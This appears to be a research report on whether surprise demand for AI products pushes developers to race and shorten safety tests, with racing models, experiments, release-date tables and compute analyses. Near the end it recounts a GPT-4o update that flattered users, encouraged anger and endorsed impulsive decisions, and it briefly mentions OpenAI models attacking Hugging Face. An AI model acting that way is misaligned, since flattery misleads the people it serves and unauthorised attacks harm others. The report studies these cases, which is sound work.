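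A surprise hit that draws in new companies could therefore reduce safety work even if no existing developer changed its estimate of how much winning is worth. But a hit also brings in money, and in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. In the same model, the extra resources lower the risk of catastrophe if there are few firms and raise it if there are many.

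### How far Gan's numbers can be trusted

Gan based the hurdle on assumptions rather than on the behaviour of real companies. The 18 months and the 75% probability of catastrophe come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that competing developers would put half their compute into capability research, then chose the value of κ that made this their best decision. The model can't be evidence that competition makes developers race, because the amount of racing was an input.

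A larger prize also has much less effect if AI is less dangerous. When Gan lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 25%, the hurdle falls from 8.3% to 1.7%, and doubling the prize would raise it only to about 2%. If the probability of catastrophe is below about 12%, developers would put more than half of their compute into research even with no prize. According to Gan, surveys of AI researchers give median probabilities of 5 to 10%. Many researchers' estimates therefore fall in the range where this calibration fails.

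The model's largest gap for studying surprise demand is that it leaves customer revenue out of developers' payoffs. In the baseline, developers use 45% of their compute to serve customers but earn nothing from it, and care only about what their business is worth at the end. Surprise demand can therefore enter the model only as a change in Π or B. In reality, customers give a developer a reason to move chips away from research, and their payments help it buy more chips later.

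Developers in the model also choose their research share once and keep it for the whole period. Doubling the prize therefore compares two races in which everyone knew the prize from the start. It doesn't show how a developer would react to news halfway through, when it may already have committed its compute. The model also fixes safety research at 5% of compute, so the hurdle describes how fast developers go but doesn't show whether they cut testing.

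### Knowing how strong a rival is

A successful launch can also show rivals how good a developer's technology is. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published as a journal article in 2016) presents a model in which this kind of knowledge usually makes a race more dangerous.

Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is larger, capability matters more and reducing safety helps less. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster.

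The variable e, called enmity, can also stand for the prize as a fraction of what the winner gets. If three teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, and μ is 1, raising e from 0.5 to 1 doubles the risk of disaster from 33% to 67%. Surprise demand that enriches only the winner raises e, while demand that multiplies every team's earnings by the same amount leaves it unchanged. The same distinction appears in Gan's model.

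The risk of disaster also depends on what the teams know. For three teams, the paper's formulas give:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 67% | 81% | 75% |

Teams that know nothing all choose the same moderate level of safety. A team that knows it is weak has to take more risk to have any chance of winning. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but it cuts safety if the second team is close behind. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.2, for example, it chooses a safety level of only 0.2. With a lead of 1 or more, it can be completely safe.

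Both rows are safest when the teams know nothing. Public knowledge is the most dangerous condition in the first row, but it is safer than private knowledge in the second, where the teams care less about losing and cutting corners helps more. A launch should therefore make the leader less careful if it reveals that two developers are nearly level, and more careful if it reveals a large gap.

This model fits the response to DeepSeek better than the response to ChatGPT. After R1, Altman acknowledged that OpenAI's lead had shrunk, which is news about capability. Google learned mainly about demand from ChatGPT, and demand would enter the model through e.

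Openness can help when developers can react to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh find that a safe pace is harder to sustain when firms can hide new models for a while, because a firm that secretly speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, teams choose their safety level only once, so they can't punish a rival for speeding up. Knowing a rival's strength can therefore be dangerous even if it is useful to know whether the rival has kept a promise to slow down.

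### An experiment with a simple race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave when speed is risky. Their main analysis covered 338 participants recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each participant played a company developing a technology and raced against one other person.

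In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned more that round. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split it.

A winner who had chosen the unsafe option in every round faced the maximum risk of losing all earnings from the race, and one who had done so in half the rounds faced half that risk. The maximum was 60% for some pairs and 90% for others. The researchers later added a group with a maximum of 10%.

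The researchers registered two main predictions before collecting the data, and the results supported neither. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but participants chose unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups, compared with 64% in the 10% group. They also expected participants' willingness to take risks, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict how often they chose unsafe, but it didn't.

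The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that participants tended to copy their rivals. After a safe choice, a participant's odds of choosing unsafe in the next round were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen unsafe. But in the type of analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered, which allows for differences between pairs, the ratio was about 1.3 and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

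The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, is weaker. In a simpler analysis, participants who were ahead were slightly more likely to make the unsafe choice, perhaps because unsafe choices had put them ahead. In the fuller analysis, participants who were behind took more risks if both players had just played safe. That result was significant in one version (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113), and the pattern reversed for participants who had just made the unsafe choice while their rival played safe. Because the researchers found these patterns after their original predictions had failed, another experiment would need to confirm them.

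The game's rules may explain much of the risk-taking. Against a rival who always plays safe, a single unsafe choice wins the whole prize. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, that choice carries a 10% risk of losing everything but raises expected earnings from 59 units to about 99. In a real market, a developer that is slightly ahead doesn't take all the customers, so it has less to gain from a small lead.

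The experiment also did not test the first half of the proposed chain, because every race had the same prize and nobody received news that it was larger than expected. The results concern what people do once they are racing, particularly whether one competitor's risk-taking spreads to another. To test the effect of surprise demand, researchers would have to announce a larger prize partway through some races and compare them with races where the prize stayed the same.

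Participants received £2 for taking part and could earn at most £5 more, so it is uncertain how well their choices predict those of companies with billions of dollars at stake. Larger stakes could make people more careful, because they have more to lose, or make winning more tempting. AI developers also have weeks or months to decide, whereas participants had two minutes for each choice. Unlike the participants, a developer's managers answer to a board and may face lawsuits if a product causes harm.

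Another difference is that a setback in the experiment hurt only the winner, while a dangerous AI system could harm rivals and the public. People might be more careful when others could get hurt, although in the models, developers take too much risk because others bear part of the harm. The experiment is some evidence that people copy a rival's risk-taking, which fits Google's decision to accept more risk after ChatGPT, but it can't show how large that effect would be in a company.

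## Have releases come faster and safety tests become shorter?

Across OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the median gap between a developer's flagship releases fell from 126 days in 2023 to 73 days in 2026. OpenAI's safety tests also reportedly became shorter, from about six months for GPT-4 in 2023 to less than a week for some testers of its o3 model in 2025. But in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each held back a powerful model for safety reasons. There is very little direct evidence that a rival's popularity shortened any particular test.

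### How often developers release a flagship

A release counts here as a flagship if it had a new name or number, the developer presented it as its best general-purpose model, and ordinary customers or programmers could use it, even as a preview. Smaller models, models for a single purpose such as coding, and releases to a few approved organisations don't count. In early 2025 OpenAI sold two lines of models side by side, so the count includes both GPT-4.5, its best model for chat, and o3, its best for reasoning.

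| Year | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | ChatGPT (30 Nov) | None | None |
| 2023 | GPT-4 (14 Mar), GPT-4 Turbo (6 Nov) | Claude (14 Mar), Claude 2 (11 Jul), Claude 2.1 (21 Nov) | Bard (21 Mar), PaLM 2 (10 May), Gemini Pro (6 Dec) |
| 2024 | GPT-4o (13 May), o1-preview (12 Sep) | Claude 3 Opus (4 Mar), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (20 Jun) | Gemini Ultra (8 Feb), Gemini 1.5 Pro (9 Apr) |
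| 2025 | GPT-4.5 (27 Feb), o3 (16 Apr), GPT-5 (7 Aug), GPT-5.1 (12 Nov), GPT-5.2 (11 Dec) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24 Feb), Opus 4 (22 May), Opus 4.1 (5 Aug), Sonnet 4.5 (29 Sep), Opus 4.5 (24 Nov) | Gemini 2.0 Pro (5 Feb), 2.5 Pro (25 Mar), 3 Pro (18 Nov) |
| 2026 | GPT-5.4 (5 Mar), GPT-5.5 (23 Apr), GPT-5.6 Sol (9 Jul), GPT-6 Astra (3 Sep), GPT-6.2 Astra (18 Nov) | Opus 4.6 (5 Feb), Opus 4.7 (16 Apr), Opus 4.8 (28 May), Fable 5 (9 Jun), Fable 5.1 (1 Sep), Fable 5.2 (9 Nov) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (19 Feb) |

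Most of the dates come from the developers' own records: Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) and *Model Release Notes* (2026), and Google's Gemini release log (2026). Most of the others come from the companies' launch announcements. The early Claude dates come from systems-analysis.ru's *Anthropic's large language models*, the GPT-5.5 date comes from AI News Today, and the GPT-6.2 date comes from Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). The count omits Claude 1.3 because systems-analysis.ru gives only the month of its release, April 2023.

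The next table gives the median number of days between flagships, with each gap assigned to the year it ended. ChatGPT was the only flagship of 2022, so the first gaps ended in 2023.

| Year | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 171 | 126 | 130 | 126 |
| 2024 | 156 | 106 | 63 | 106 |
| 2025 | 97 | 75 | 238 | 87 |
| 2026 | 76 | 70 | At least 125 | 73 |

OpenAI and Anthropic released models faster each year, though each had only two gaps between releases in 2023 and two in 2024. Google shows no such trend. It missed its June 2026 launch date for Gemini 3.5 Pro and was still testing the model with partners in late July, according to 9to5Google's *What Google has teased about Gemini 4* (2026). By then, 157 days had passed since its previous flagship. The table leaves out Google's releases after July, but one or two more gaps of any length would leave the combined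 2026 median between 70 and 76 days.

Google started releasing models more often, if smaller ones count. While Gemini 3.5 Pro was late, Google announced three models from its cheaper Flash line. In July, it told investors that it would release new models and updates almost every month. Aragon Research's *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2* interpreted this as a response to the pace of OpenAI and Anthropic.

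The same difference appears at Anthropic, which launched five flagships in 2025 and six in 2026 by early November. Counting smaller publicly available models, its launches doubled from six to twelve. Safety testers have to cover all of them, so with the same number of testers and the same methods, each launch would have received about half as much attention.

General impressions of speed can therefore mislead. The 56 days between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra were one of OpenAI's shortest gaps between flagship releases. Yet on the day Astra came out, Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) described OpenAI as having fallen behind the breakneck pace of its rivals.

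### Why the gaps shrank

Releases have come faster partly because developers now release smaller improvements. Anthropic took four months to get from Claude 1 to Claude 2 and eight to get to Claude 3, but the next two generations took about 15 and 13 months. Its median gap between flagships still almost halved over the same years because it released more versions within each generation. OpenAI sped up even when measured by whole-number generations, taking 29 months to get from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and 13 months to get from GPT-5 to GPT-6. Companies choose version numbers partly for marketing, so they are only a rough measure of how much the models changed.

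More computing power would also allow faster releases. OpenAI's compute grew more than ninefold between 2023 and 2025, while the median gap between its releases fell by less than half. Extra compute could therefore explain the whole drop, although developers also spent much of it on larger models and on serving customers.

AI-written code is a third possible cause. Amodei said in October 2025 that Claude was writing about 90% of the code on many of Anthropic's teams. But programming is only part of building a model, and a team that writes code ten times as fast may still have to wait for a training run to finish. If compute or AI-written code sped up development, models should also have improved more each year, whereas smaller updates alone would split the same yearly progress into more releases.

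Release dates also depend on when a company decides to launch a model it has already built. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* reproduces a chart in which METR, an organisation that tests AI models, dates Anthropic's internal models by when most employees could use them. An early version of Mythos, Anthropic's most powerful line, reached employees in late February 2026. The public got a model of that class, Fable 5, about 15 weeks later. In the meantime Anthropic released Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, the second 12 days before Fable 5. Anthropic must have been developing these models in parallel, so the 12-day gap doesn't measure how long Fable 5 took to build or test.

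Brinton calculates that from late February to late September, Anthropic's internal models were an average of about five points ahead of its public ones on a capability index. A developer that has a stronger unreleased model can respond quickly to a rival's launch without speeding up its research.

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic twice launched important models on the same day. On 5 February, Anthropic released Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. On 22 September, Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol, both a step below the companies' top models. The shared dates could be coincidences. If not, at least one company probably moved the launch of a finished model by a few days. That could cut into last-minute testing but would hardly change the pace of development.

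Surprise demand for Astra overwhelmed OpenAI's servers in September 2026, but it doesn't seem to have made Anthropic release its next flagship faster. Anthropic released that model 69 days after its previous flagship, almost exactly its median gap between flagships for the year. Anthropic may still have changed its longer-term plans.

OpenAI's shortest gap between flagship releases did follow a rival's success. It released GPT-5.2 29 days after GPT-5.1, during the "code red" that Altman had declared over Google's Gemini 3. The next flagship took 84 days, so the two gaps averaged about 57. If the code red brought GPT-5.2 forward by three weeks, the gaps would otherwise have been 50 and 63 days, with the same average. A company can rush one launch without releasing the next one any sooner.

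### How long testers have had

OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) that it had spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer after training the model. This work included changing the model's behaviour as well as testing it, and most of it took place before ChatGPT's success could have put pressure on the schedule.

The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests for GPT-4o into one week that spring. Employees said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. A spokesperson admitted that the launch had been stressful for staff but denied that OpenAI had cut corners. The Wall Street Journal later reported that the testers had nine days, worked up to 20 hours a day, and had no time to double-check their results.

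According to the Journal's sources, an analysis after the launch found that GPT-4o exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion, the ability to change people's opinions. OpenAI's published assessment that August rated the model medium risk overall, solely because of persuasion, and the company's rules allowed it to release medium-risk models. So even if the sources are right, more time for testing might have changed the rating without stopping the launch.

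In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, down from several months. It cited eight people familiar with the process. Some testers had less than a week with o3, while one person who had tested GPT-4 said they had been given six months. METR wrote that it had tested o3 before release "in a relatively short time" and with simple tools, and that the model could probably do better than the results showed.

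Another measure for 2026 is the time between restricted and public releases. On 7 April Anthropic gave invited organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix security flaws in software. It had judged the model too dangerous for general release, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public 63 days after the restricted release. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead when someone asks Fable 5 about certain dangerous topics.

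OpenAI also released GPT-5.6 in stages. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI upgrading ChatGPT and Codex with new GPT-5.6 models in limited release* notes that selected customers got the model first, two months after GPT-5.5. The public got it roughly two weeks later, on 9 July. In tests on the web browsers Chromium and Firefox, GPT-5.6 Sol had found bugs and some components of an attack, but had not built a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* says one reason for the staged release is that no set of tests can cover every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

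| Release | Reported time | What happened in that time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | More than six months | OpenAI tested the model and changed its behaviour |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | A week, or nine days | OpenAI's staff ran safety tests |
| o3, April 2025 | Less than a week for some testers | Staff and outside groups ran tests |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 63 days | Invited organisations used a related model |
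| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | About two weeks | Selected customers used the model |

The first three rows support the claim that OpenAI's testing became much shorter between 2023 and 2025, although the six months for GPT-4 covered more kinds of work. The last two rows do not show that the trend reversed. A customer using a model for ordinary work may come across a problem, but isn't running planned safety tests. The organisations that used Mythos Preview were looking for flaws in software rather than in the model.

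Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety tests after it found that the model might reach the "critical" level of OpenAI's cybersecurity scale. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach that level, and limited the strongest of these abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

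### What a shorter test can miss

A shorter test can involve as much work as a longer one. Ten people who test a model for 26 weeks do 260 person-weeks of work. If a developer later employs 60 testers and automation lets each of them do twice as much, they do as much in three weeks as would previously have taken 360 person-weeks. Johannes Heidecke, who led safety systems at OpenAI, told the Financial Times that automated tests had made the process more efficient. OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework also relies on automated tests to keep up with more frequent releases.

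A small update may need less testing too. If a developer has changed only how a model uses a web browser, it can probably reuse many of the results from its earlier biology tests. The risk is that several updates, each too small to justify a full test, add up to a large change that isn't apparent from the version numbers.

More testers can't speed up every kind of test. If one experiment takes two weeks and its result determines what to try in the next two-week experiment, the two take four weeks however many people work on them. A person who tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that testers discovered some dangerous capabilities only two months into the work. A one-week test could not have found them unless testers had become much faster at noticing such capabilities.

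Testing time may matter more as models become more capable. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) argues for a minimum waiting period and points out that some problems of stronger models are harder to bring out in a short test. These include problems that appear when many copies of a model work together, when one works on a long task, or when it builds up memories. To see how an agent behaves after a month of work for one company, testers may have to let it work for about a month, although they can run many such trials at once.

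Testers also need to examine the version that the public will get. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sometimes tested earlier versions of a model and then released an improved one. OpenAI replied that the versions it tested were "basically identical" to those it released. If that is right, testing an early version is a sensible way to gain time, but weeks of test results might not apply to the released model if late training changed its behaviour.

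OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it would let outside groups examine models during training, not only shortly before release. This could give evaluators months more with a model, even if their time with the near-final version stayed the same. But OpenAI did not name any groups or say what access they would get (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*).

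The number of days spent on testing is also a weak measure of how likely testers are to find a serious problem, because extra time helps little if the tests are poor. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) describes doubts about the science of testing and the independence of the outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI are using more. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) argues that the newest models have exposed the limits of current tests.

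### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Some developers' safety rules take competitors' behaviour into account. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets the safeguards the company needs before it releases a dangerous model. Since April 2025, it has allowed OpenAI to adjust these requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to confirm first that the risks have changed, and to announce any adjustment publicly. It must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

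The argument for such a clause is that one company's caution achieves little if people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. But two companies with similar clauses could each use the other's lapse as a reason to reduce its own safeguards. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival limits how far it could reduce them in any one step, but the two companies could still take any number of steps.

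The October 2024 version of Anthropic's equivalent rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had a similar clause. Anthropic said it might lower its own required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without adequate safeguards. It reasoned that its own models would then add only a little to the risk. It also promised to acknowledge the danger and to press the US government for regulation.

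In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its central promise not to train more powerful models unless it had adequate safeguards. The new version of its policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. According to Time, Anthropic now promises to delay development if its leaders think both that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. It also promises to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts.

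*AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) attributes the change to competitive pressure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denied to Time that the company had given in to the market, but said it made little sense to bind itself alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". His explanation is direct evidence that the speed of rivals' AI development influenced a safety policy, but it does not concern how many customers those rivals had.

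A surprise hit would not by itself trigger OpenAI's clause, because a popular model is not necessarily dangerous. It could affect Anthropic's promise indirectly, if a rival's success persuaded Anthropic's leaders that they were no longer ahead. Both policies mainly concern the safeguards a company needs, so a company could shorten its testing without using either clause.

### Evidence that a rival's popularity shortened a test

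To show that a surprise hit shortened a test, a researcher would need to know the test length the developer had planned before the hit, the actual length afterwards, and the reason for the change. Companies rarely publish any of these.

GPT-4o is the best-documented case of a rival affecting a safety test. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's executives wanted to launch it before Google's annual developer conference, to draw attention away from Google. OpenAI launched it on 13 May 2024, the day before the conference. The pressure came from the conference date, which Google had announced months earlier, rather than from a surprise. At the time, ChatGPT was far more popular than Google's chatbot.

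The case of o3 is less clear. The Financial Times' sources blamed competition in general for the shorter tests. OpenAI released o3 about three months after DeepSeek's app became a hit. The app's popularity may have contributed, but the price and quality of R1, the model behind it, may have too.

Google's release of Bard is still the closest match to a case in which surprise demand shortened safety tests. ChatGPT had revealed more about demand than about technology, and Google responded with a "Green Lane" for faster reviews and overruled an evaluation that found Bard unready. But no published account gives the number of days Google had planned to test Bard or the number it spent. The evidence does show that Google lowered its standard for release, which may have mattered more than a shorter test would have.

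The delays of 2026 are evidence that more competition doesn't always mean less testing. OpenAI slowed Astra down while Anthropic was reporting higher revenue, and Anthropic kept Mythos from the public for two months while OpenAI was releasing GPT-5.5. Each developer had found a specific danger in its own model. OpenAI's models had also recently attacked the software platform Hugging Face, which gave it another reason to be careful. Google's delay of Gemini 3.5 Pro is weaker evidence, since Google said only that it would release the model when it was ready, and it may have been improving the model's quality instead of its safety.

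Developers had an interest in announcing these delays, because a company that adds testing time can present itself as responsible. They have reason to keep quiet about shortening tests. The cuts to the tests of GPT-4o and o3 became known only because employees and testers talked to journalists, so other cuts may have gone unreported.

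## Can surprise demand also slow development or help safety?

Surprise demand can slow AI development by taking chips from research, but developers with popular products have usually found more chips within months. Whether the slowdown makes AI safer depends on which research gets fewer chips. Heavy use of popular products has also exposed failures that tests missed, and ChatGPT's popularity helped bring about new laws and government testing institutes.

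### Which research loses the chips

Forbes reported in 2023 that in the weeks after ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI moved the chatbot's traffic onto the supercomputer it used for training, and work on GPT-4 became a lower priority. OpenAI had already trained GPT-4, so much of the remaining work was on testing the model and making it safer. The surge in demand may therefore have delayed safety work as well as the release.

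If a developer's total compute is fixed, its shares have to add up:

customers + capability research + safety research = 1.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) starts from the same compute split as the racing model, with 45% for customers, 50% for capability research and 5% for safety research. If a surprise hit raises the customers' share to 60%, research as a whole loses 15 percentage points. Safety research has only 5 points to lose, so capability research must lose at least 10.

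The period and the 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed are also the same. Capability research advances with the square root of its compute. Safety knowledge builds up month by month and reduces all later danger. Half of that learning needs no dedicated compute, because staff can learn from models already in use, and the other half grows with the square root of safety's share. If each split lasts for the whole period, Gan's equations give:

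| Who gives up the 15 points | Capability research | Safety research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (customers stay at 45%) | 50% | 5% | 18 months | 75% |
| Capability research alone | 35% | 5% | 20.1 months | 71% |
| Both, in proportion | 36.4% | 3.6% | 19.8 months | 75% |
| Safety research gives 5, capability research 10 | 40% | 0% | 19.3 months | 93% |

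Surprise demand slows capability research in all three cases, but it reduces the danger only if safety research keeps its chips. With proportional cuts, the extra two months of learning almost exactly make up for the lost safety compute. (Gan never lets the safety share fall below 5%, so the last two rows stretch the model beyond the range in the paper.)

Slower capability research can increase the total danger in this model. Some danger comes with each gain in capability, however slowly it arrives. The rest builds up each month that AI of a given capability is in use, and slower progress means more such months. In Gan's main comparison, slowing capability research increases the total danger if safety research is less than about 16% as productive as the paper assumes. The model also leaves out any danger from the new customers, such as more people misusing the product.

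Nobody outside the companies can check which research loses compute in a shortage. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The share in Gan's baseline is 9%. Because Anthropic's estimate covers a single week, it doesn't show whether Anthropic's share had fallen since demand surged that spring.

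### Where extra safety compute should come from

Gan asks whether a regulator who wants more safety research should take the compute for it from customers or from capability research. If it comes from customers, they get less service now, but better models still arrive on the original dates. If it comes from capability research, customers keep their service but wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research would free up when the period ends.

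Taking compute from capability research reduces danger by 25% more than taking the same amount from customers, because the resulting delay gives safety researchers more time. The delay can also make customers lose more. In the baseline, taking compute from capability research causes customers less loss for the same reduction in danger if they would get less than 63.5% of all compute after the period ends. If they could use nearly all of it, they would lose a lot with each month of delay, and a regulator should take the compute from customers instead.

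Taking compute for extra safety work from capability research also becomes the better option when that research starts with more than 64% of compute, because losing one percentage point then delays it less. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan concludes that Anthropic should make room for extra safety work by slowing capability research rather than by rationing customers further. But the 73% includes free users and Anthropic's internal use, so the share for research could be below 64%.

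In the baseline, when safety research gets compute matters more than where the compute comes from. Suppose customers give up about two months' worth of service, spread over the period. If safety research gets a constant 14.8% of compute in return, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. If it gets more than a third at the start and less later, the probability falls to 51%, because knowledge gained early protects against more of the danger. A surprise hit that displaced safety research would therefore do the most harm early in the period.

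A rise in demand doesn't necessarily change whether compute should be taken from customers or from capability research. If every use of AI became twice as valuable, both now and after the period, the value lost by taking compute from either would rise by the same proportion. A temporary surge would mainly raise the value lost by taking it from customers, which favours taking it from capability research.

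These results describe what a regulator should do, not how a company would react to a surge in demand. The developer in the model has no goals of its own, and its compute grows at the same rate however much customers pay. In practice, companies use the revenue from a popular release to buy more chips.

### How long the slowdown lasts

The slowdown lasts only until the developer has enough new chips to meet the extra demand without taking compute from research. Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute, split as before into 45 for customers, 50 for capability research and 5 for safety research. If it adds 37.5 units for customers, their share rises to 60% (82.5 of 137.5 units), while capability research still has 50 units and safety research still has 5.

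Anthropic went from a shortage of computing power to looser usage limits within a few months in 2026. Its annualised sales more than doubled to $19 billion in the first two months of the year, and its service became less reliable because its servers could not keep up, according to The Information. By early April, paying customers were running into usage limits and outages, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported. On 6 May, Anthropic announced that it was renting Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 chips. The same day, it doubled the five-hour usage limits for Claude Code and stopped reducing them at peak times.

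The rental probably did little to slow the other company's research. Musk wrote that he was willing to lease Colossus 1 because his AI company had already moved its training to a newer site, Colossus 2, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. A competitor could also take back much of Anthropic's capacity within three months. SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), says the payments run until May 2029, which would total roughly $45 billion, but either side can end the agreements with 90 days' notice.

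Popularity also brought Anthropic money for chips it would control for longer. In May it raised $65 billion from investors. Its finance chief, Krishna Rao, said the money would help the company serve "historic demand" and stay at the research frontier, according to Wealth Professional's *Anthropic files for IPO as AI giant nears $1T valuation*. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic also generated $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of the year.

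Anthropic seems to have made customers wait rather than take compute from its research. According to Gan's reading of the prospectus, paying customers accounted for at most 38% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026, when demand most exceeded its plans. Total compute spending quadrupled between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. If the two ceilings were the actual shares in those quarters, compute spending on paying customers grew about 2.8-fold and all other compute spending grew about 4.7-fold. The comparison is rough, because it measures dollars rather than chips and some of the other spending went to free users.

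Outside researchers at METR also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate. Progress might have been even faster without the shortage, but any slowdown it caused was too small to offset the speedup.

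A shortage may affect releases more than research. The Information reports that a draft announcement, which Anthropic accidentally made public, described its next flagship model, Claude Mythos, as very expensive to run. The model's dangers may have been reason enough to keep it from the public, but Anthropic was already rationing its existing models and would have struggled to serve a more expensive one to everybody.

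Future slowdowns could last longer. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. That left them room to grow by outbidding other buyers. Once they hold most of the supply, they can expand only about as fast as factories make new chips.

AI agents could also make demand grow faster than the number of users. As 许 notes in *OpenAI高管：Astra需求太猛，新的Pro订阅或被迫暂停*, total use depends on the number of agents, how many tasks each one does and how much computing each task needs. If the number of agents rises by 20% and the computing per agent rises 3.3-fold, total use roughly quadruples.

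### What wide use reveals

OpenAI argued in *Our approach to AI safety* that no laboratory can predict all the ways people will use or abuse a system. It therefore favoured releasing each system, with safeguards, to a steadily growing group and learning from what happens. It also argued that society needs time to adjust to more capable AI. On this view, a popular product can make later, more powerful ones safer.

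Large numbers of users help most with finding rare failures. If a model does something harmful in one conversation out of 100,000, testers who hold 10,000 conversations have about a 10% chance of seeing it. A million users with one conversation each will see it about ten times. But the failure could hurt those ten people, so this way of learning suits mistakes that are minor or easy to reverse.

Surprise demand makes a release less gradual than the developer planned. OpenAI still learned from ChatGPT's first users, but there were far more of them than it had expected, so any mistake reached far more people.

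OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o in April 2025 partly supports its argument. Public use revealed within days a problem that OpenAI's review had not stopped. OpenAI began releasing an update to the model on 24 April, and by the 27th it could see that something was wrong. The updated model flattered people, encouraged their anger and endorsed impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update the next day and finished about 24 hours later. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

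But OpenAI could have found the model's sycophancy, its tendency to flatter and agree, without hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that some of its expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. It released the update anyway because its standard tests looked good and a small group of users who tried it had liked it. None of the tests it required before a launch measured sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's written rules for its models had a section against sycophancy. OpenAI therefore knew about this kind of failure and could have tested for it.

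The case also shows a weakness in gradual release. The small trial was a limited public release, and its results were misleading because people often like being flattered. User feedback probably helped cause the problem too. OpenAI had begun training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and thought that this and other changes had weakened the training signal that kept flattery in check. Collecting more ratings, as a popular product does, doesn't correct a preference that most users share.

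OpenAI made changes that could outlast the episode. It added tests for sycophancy and promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour even when its metrics looked good. It also realised how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier, and said such use would become a larger part of its safety work.

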